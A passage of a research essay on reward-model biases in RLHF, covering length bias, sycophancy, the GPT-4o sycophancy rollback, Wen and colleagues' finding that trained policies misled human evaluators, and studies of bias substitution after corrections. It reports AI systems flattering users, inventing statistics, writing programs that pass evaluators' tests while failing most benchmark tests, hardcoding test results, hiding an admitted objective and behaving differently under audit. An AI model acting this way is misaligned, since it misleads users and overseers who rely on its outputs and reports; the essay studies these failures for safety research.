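Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3.0 the tenth time (invented figures). Agreement averages only 0.3, so a developer who compared averages would see nothing wrong. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 17% of the time at a $\beta$ of 2, 21% at 1 and 58% at 0.5. The same reward can therefore reduce sycophancy under light optimization (high $\beta$) and greatly increase it under heavy optimization (low $\beta$).

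The formula holds for any behaviour, visible or hidden, that an answer either has or lacks, such as padding, agreement or a convincing falsehood. Its factor $q(1-q)$ is zero if the reference model never produces the behaviour. A strategy that depends on understanding the judge could therefore remain rare because the policy seldom tries it, even if it would score well. Shapira and colleagues also measured real reward models and report that gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

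### A bias that got past the tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a bias can escape notice even when it isn't especially well hidden. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mentioned earlier, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

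Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on testing by its own experts. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, though the concern some of them raised was about tone and style. OpenAI released the model, giving the positive numbers more weight than the experts' impressions.

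The trial was poorly suited to finding this problem, because a model whose reward has wrongly taught it to please users will look better on a test of whether users are pleased. But the bias was easy enough to see in wider use. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. A test that varied the user's opinion, like those Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, might have caught it earlier.

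Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. If so, availability would matter for policies much as it does for reward models. But OpenAI's account doesn't compare results with and without the thumbs-up signal, so it can't confirm the intuition or the company's own diagnosis.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Persuasive errors are harder to catch because the people checking an answer may come to believe it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF could lead people to believe wrong answers without anyone intending it.

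In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built for this task and another against a general reward model fitted to users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a policy wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The training reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

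| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after RLHF as before it, spending slightly longer on the programs.

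The trained policies invented statistics, picked misleading quotations and made consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. After training, the wrong programs were more tangled and used fewer helper functions. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

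The programming result counts against part of the original objection. The reward there contained no information about what people believe, so the policy didn't need a model of its human judges to mislead them. It only had to find programs that passed simple tests, and people happened to use simple tests too. As with deceptive inflation, a policy can therefore learn by trial and error to produce outputs that deceive people in ways they struggle to detect.

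Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's activations. An earlier version of their probe, also built from differences between activations, had identified a deliberately corrupted model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but the method did little better than chance on their own model. The deception may have been better hidden, or there may have been nothing to detect, because a policy can learn a convincing style without representing its own answers as false.

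### Could the judge have known better?

Critics who examined the published code argue that the question-answering setup made reward hacking nearly unavoidable. During RLHF, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no basis for judging whether it was. The policy received only the beginning of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as not containing enough information to settle the answer.

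The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose with the reward, to above 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They ran no human evaluation and didn't repeat the version with the task-specific reward. They expect the issues to matter less for programming, where the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

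The original researchers reply that they used weak reward models deliberately, because real judges often lack the time to check a long text and other developers also shorten their inputs to save computing power. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

The reply is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of weak supervision. But a policy that can't find the right answer, trained by a reward model that can't recognize it, has little to learn except how to sound convincing. The question-answering results therefore don't show that training would favour "seem good" over "be good" if the policy could learn either. Wen and colleagues' control experiment suggests it would not. When they trained on true correctness, the policy became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

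For cues at several depths, the bias is worst where the evaluator is least able to judge quality. This pattern seems to carry over from length, but it supports a claim about weak evaluators more than the claim that training selects for appearances.

### The visible part of a larger problem?

Length bias may be the easily seen part of a general tendency that also covers hidden cues, or it may be that only easy cues like length get selected in this way. A list of known biases can't show which is true, because most of the biases on it would be visible in either case.

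Finding a hidden bias in a reward model is stronger evidence about how many exist than finding none. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding any particular hidden bias. If there are ten, the chance of finding exactly one is 39%. If there is only one, it is 10%. A single discovery would favour the larger number by about four to one, while finding none would favour the smaller number by about two and a half to one. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and the result depends heavily on it.

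Findings about visible cues may carry over to hidden ones because training does not depend on whether people can see a cue. A cue can be easy for a network to learn even if no reader would notice it, and optimization will amplify it if it raises the score. However, none of the biases in this section clearly required a model of the evaluator. A reward model can detect agreement by comparing the answer with what the user wrote, and Wen and colleagues' policies could learn from their scores alone. The best example of a deeper proxy remains the late o3 checkpoint's sensitivity to its grader, which ordinary tests might well have missed, but no evidence links that result to length bias.

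A controlled comparison would help. Researchers could plant three cues that each agree with the labels 60% of the time:

- bold type, which readers notice at once;
- a slight change in the frequency of common words, which a network can detect but readers would probably miss;
- agreement with a belief that the rater never states but that a careful reader could infer from the conversation.

If a reward model gave similar weight to the first two cues, visibility to people wouldn't matter, and the known biases would probably be a small sample of the total. If it learned the third cue only weakly, even with plenty of data, that would support the view that deeper cues are different. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the difference shrinks as models improve.

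Evidence on whether larger models are more sycophantic is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger language models were more sycophantic. But between two of Fein and colleagues' reward models that shared a training pipeline, the larger was less sycophantic. The model with 8 billion parameters sided with a wrong user 24% of the time, compared with 43% for the model with 0.6 billion. The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it could answer.

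It would also help to repeat Wen and colleagues' human study with a reward model that has the full passage and can judge the answers well. If approval still rose faster than correctness, weak supervision would no longer be enough to explain the gap, and the case for a general tendency would be much stronger. If the two rose together, as accuracy and reward did in the critics' rerun, persuasive errors would look more like a result of giving the judge too little information.

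## What happens when developers remove the length bias?

If training selects whichever cue correlates with reward and is easy to use, removing one cue may only lead the model to rely on another. If proxy goals are selected in the same way, a developer who corrects a known proxy may end up with a system that follows a different one. Developers have spent years trying to remove length bias, so we can test this prediction against their results.

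Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 extra points to padded answers and 0.5 to flattering ones, and scores everything else the same. The reference model pads 1% of its answers and flatters the user in another 1%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each bonus multiplies the odds of that kind of answer over a plain one by 148, so the best policy pads about 38% of its answers, flatters in 38% and writes plainly in 25%. If a developer then removes the length bonus, padding almost disappears, and its share is split between the other two kinds of answer. Plain answers rise to 40%, but flattery rises to 60%, although its bonus hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of result "bias substitution". Whether users are better off depends on which of the two faults is worse.

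### How the corrections work

One correction is to balance the training data by length, which Singhal and colleagues also tried. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, using WebGPT data and Vicuna-7B, an open language model. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and the reward model again became slightly worse at predicting raters' choices.

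A length penalty subtracts from the reward for each token while the policy trains, without changing the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's answers change, so a penalty that fits at the start of a run may not fit later.

Their own method gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss pushes information about length into $r_L$ and out of $r_Q$:

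$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. After training the reward model, developers discard $r_L$ and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone. Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal answer length so that a judge's preference for long answers couldn't determine the result. Policies trained on $r_Q$ scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty and a reward cap, even though the researchers had put more effort into tuning the latter.

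A correlation of this kind assumes that reward rises with length in a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to track the reward using only an answer's length. This gives a curve of reward against length. The reward model then continues training on the preference data, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the curve. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the curve is updated as the bias changes.

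The fitted curves rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped for the longest, much like the win rates Hu and colleagues found with GPT-4 as a judge. A straight-line penalty fitted to the short answers would keep subtracting points as answers got longer, even where the extra length had added little to the score.

Developers can also correct the evaluation. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judge compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, using the difference in length as one input, and estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. By this measure, Zhao and colleagues' reward model improved the policies trained with it while making them less verbose. But the adjustment corrects only for length, so if the judge rates flattering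 answers higher, a policy that has replaced padding with flattery will still look better than it is.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

Balancing, ODIN and the fitted curve are all meant to produce scores that don't correlate with length. That is the right target only if better answers don't tend to be longer. If they do, a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length must be penalizing long answers.

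Bu and colleagues argue that this happens in practice because some questions call for long answers. They divided their test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones and compared four reward models:

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
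| Balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The adaptive model is their own. It adds a third output, $p(x)$, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r = r_Q + p(x)\,r_L$$

The corrections more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs in two of the three cases. However, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative length of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what the question called for. The standard model does worse than chance on the length-neutral pairs, which suggests that raters mostly chose the shorter answer in them. If so, any reduction in the length bonus will add errors on the length-sensitive pairs and remove them on the length-neutral pairs, whether or not the bonus was justified.

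Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off and considered it a success. They note that ranking answers by length alone, without understanding the text, would be right whenever the preferred answer is longer, which was the case in 58% of their pairs. A reward model can therefore raise its overall accuracy by relying on length, and a small loss of accuracy may only mean that it has stopped doing so. But a reward model that had learned to ignore useful detail would show the same pattern, and checking it against labels from raters who may themselves favour length can't show which of the two happened.

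The trained policies are better evidence. GPT-4o preferred the standard policy's answers to the balanced policy's by 45% to 25%, with the rest tied, and by 56% to 20% on length-sensitive data. The ODIN policy also lost to the standard policy on length-sensitive data, by 40% to 26%, but won on length-neutral data by 30% to 22%. Only the adaptive policy beat the standard one on both kinds of data. GPT-4o may favour long answers, and the balanced policy's answers were less than half as long as the standard policy's. They were much shorter than the 198 tokens the model wrote before reinforcement learning, so in this case balancing seems to have made training favour short answers instead of long ones.

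### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

None of these results shows what happened to the policies' other faults. Lamparth and colleagues measured some of them in an experiment with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO against a recent reward model from the Skywork family. For an answer with $n$ tokens, the reward was

$$\tilde R = R_{RM} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

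They used three penalty strengths, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that the model was more confident in the correct one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for the changes.

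A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the link between length and hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds length, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to answers without it.

This may not show training moving on to the next proxy, for two reasons. First, the length penalty directly rewards the policy for dropping hedges, so confidence could rise even if it had no effect on the reward model's score. Second, the researchers chose the size of the penalty without estimating how much the reward model favoured length. Some newer reward models already penalize verbosity, so the penalty may have added pressure for brevity where there was little length bias to remove. A run with a penalty just large enough to cancel a measured length bonus would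 be a better test.

The results also don't show that every bias linked to length changes with it. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty might also increase sycophancy. But in the GRPO runs, the rate at which the model gave in to users didn't change significantly.

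### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. They compare the two policies on the true quality of their answers and on every known bias except the one the correction targets.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
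| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the GRPO result as harmful substitution. A silent non-op can occur when the policy had hardly used the bias. The classes on the right include any change in another bias, even an improvement. If removing a length bonus also made a policy less flattering and more accurate, the formal label would still be "contaminated success".

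The same correction can also fall into different classes depending on the data developers use to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, which they call audit-distribution sensitivity. For example, a correction estimated from human judgements might succeed where one estimated from a language model's judgements fails.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Most developers evaluate a reward model on a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the developers know the true quality of every test answer.

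The reason is that the policy writes its own answers. The opening example, with its bonuses for length and flattery, shows how this works. Suppose plain answers have a quality of 1.0, padded ones 0.9, rambling ones 0.3, detailed ones 1.2 and flattering ones 0.5. The padded, rambling and detailed answers are all long, and the reward model gives them the same length bonus. The test set contains all five kinds, mixed so that long answers are on average as good as plain ones. The developer removes the length bonus, and the test shows that length no longer affects the score.

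Now apply the original and the corrected reward to four reference models, each of which writes plain answers except where the table says otherwise:

| The reference model also writes | Share of flattering answers | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% padded | 0% → 0% | 0.94 → 1.00 | Successful mitigation |
| 1% rambling, 1% flattering | 38% → 60% | 0.55 → 0.70 | Contaminated success |
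| 1% padded, 1% flattering | 38% → 60% | 0.77 → 0.70 | Harmful substitution |
| 1% long and detailed | 0% → 0% | 1.12 → 1.00 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are identical. Only the reference model differs, and the test set does not depend on it.

The published proof has the same structure but uses features that vary continuously. Suppose the reward model adds $a$ points per unit of length, and length has a correlation of $\rho$ with some other feature in the reference model's answers. With both features measured in standard deviations and normally distributed, removing the bonus changes the average of the other feature by

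$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}$$

If confident answers tend to be short, $\rho$ is negative and confidence rises. The formula has no term for how much the reward model rewards confidence, so the other feature changes here only because it was correlated with length. Correcting for length can therefore shift a feature that was not being rewarded.

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference model. A developer who draws the test answers from the model they are about to train will see the correlations present before training. This only partly solves the problem, because optimization can make rare kinds of answers common, as in the table, and a sample of a hundred answers will often contain none of them.

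### Published corrections under optimization

One published method estimates the length bonus by comparing each answer's score with the scores of answers of similar length, then subtracts that bonus from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers.

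A policy, though, gains only by giving a higher-scoring answer to the same prompt. After the correction, the four most advanced reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. This can happen when some prompts lead to answers that are both longer and higher-scoring, because the method has to penalize length within prompts to cancel that pattern across them. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell below its starting level in two cases and improved in two others. On school mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

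A change in the reward's scale can also make an accurate correction look like overcorrection. Suppose that a reward is the sum of true quality and a length bonus, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the reference model's answers. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy's average quality is 1.5 standard deviations above the reference model's. Removing the bonus leaves only true quality in the reward, yet the average falls to 1.0 because the reward's scale is smaller and the policy moves less far from the reference model. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.58, the policy moves as far as it did before and its average quality reaches 1.73. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to report the scale of the reward before and after a correction.

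Their main remedy is to run the optimization and examine the resulting answers. They prove that measuring true quality and the average level of each known bias under both optimized policies is enough to classify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because those quantities define the classes. But true quality is hard to measure, and developers who could measure it wouldn't need a reward model. In practice, developers have to use substitutes, such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

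For a practical version, Lamparth and colleagues recommend choosing the best of several answers or doing a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two reference models from different families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Even a perfect result would rule out substitution only among the biases developers measured.

By this standard, none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has been shown to succeed. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another twelve improved the quality of the policy's answers, but researchers didn't report enough about other biases to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, researchers didn't measure the effect on policy quality. The survey therefore mainly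 reveals missing measurements. It doesn't show that substitution is common, and the twelve improvements support the view that removing a known bias often helps.

### When correctness is checkable

Companies also have a reason to shorten the reasoning that models write before answering, because it costs money to produce. In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of doing so. They trained small open models on mathematics problems with the reward

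$$R = A\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $z$ measures how long the attempt was compared with other correct attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. By contrast, the penalty in the Llama experiment rewarded brevity whether or not the answer was right.

The side effects were mild. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, it was right 94% of the time before training and 84% afterwards, with 100 attempts each. In half of the failures, it checked whole paragraphs at once instead of going word by word as it had before. In two programming tasks, the trained model often left out parts of the code it was supposed to copy unchanged. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part needed editing, the model stopped leaving that part out. It had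 skipped only code that made no difference to the program's new structure, but the result would still be incomplete for a user who asked for all of the code.

One result was evidence against the worry that shorter reasoning hides more. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. After training with the penalty, the models' written reasoning more often acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Shorter reasoning alone explained less than half of the increase in the most heavily penalized model, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. The finding also depends on what counts as acknowledgment, since an earlier study that counted any mention of the hint reported a decrease.

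On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a language model acting as judge detected no clear change in confident false statements. This measure is much cruder than the one in the Llama experiment, so the results don't contradict each other. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the project provides little evidence about learned reward models because its reward for correctness came from known solutions. It does suggest that a length penalty does less damage when the rest of the reward tracks what developers want, since the policy can't increase its reward by sacrificing correctness for brevity.

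### Correcting a goal

The calculation with padding and flattery applies to any behaviours that earn reward, whatever produces them. If a coding model can pass faulty tests by either editing them or hardcoding the expected results, and developers block only the editing, further training will favour hardcoding. Even a policy with only habits would shift this way, as long as it sometimes tries hardcoding. A policy that aims to please its grader might also look for exploits it had never tried, so blocking known ones would do less to make it honest.

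The advice to test beyond the corrected cases also applies to alignment training. Lamparth and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of reward hacking in its production environments, which found that safety training appeared to work on prompts like those used in the training, but misalignment persisted when the model acted as an agent. As with the reward models, the good-looking results came from situations where developers had applied the correction.

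The corrections are much harder to transfer to a policy's goal. A reward is a number, so developers can subtract a length penalty from it and rescore thousands of stored answers without retraining. A policy has no separate output for its goal. Fein and colleagues could find a direction for length because they knew which answers were verbose. To find one for a goal, researchers would need examples of the policy pursuing it and not pursuing it. Those examples are hard to collect when the intended goal and the proxy produce the same behaviour.

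Developers can instead train the policy against signs of the wrong goal, but this may remove only the signs. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their model to stop admitting its objective, but it kept the objective. A developer who penalized every admission of reward-seeking might get the same result by accident.

Retesting is also less reliable for a policy than for a reward model. A reward model gives the same answer the same score whether or not anyone is auditing it, but a policy may recognize a test and behave differently. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune models for each comparison instead of only prompting them.

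Developers who suspect that a model has learned the wrong goal could go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again with a better reward, without having to find the goal inside the network. But retraining a large model is expensive, and they would still need a way to test whether the new policy's goal was better than the old one's.
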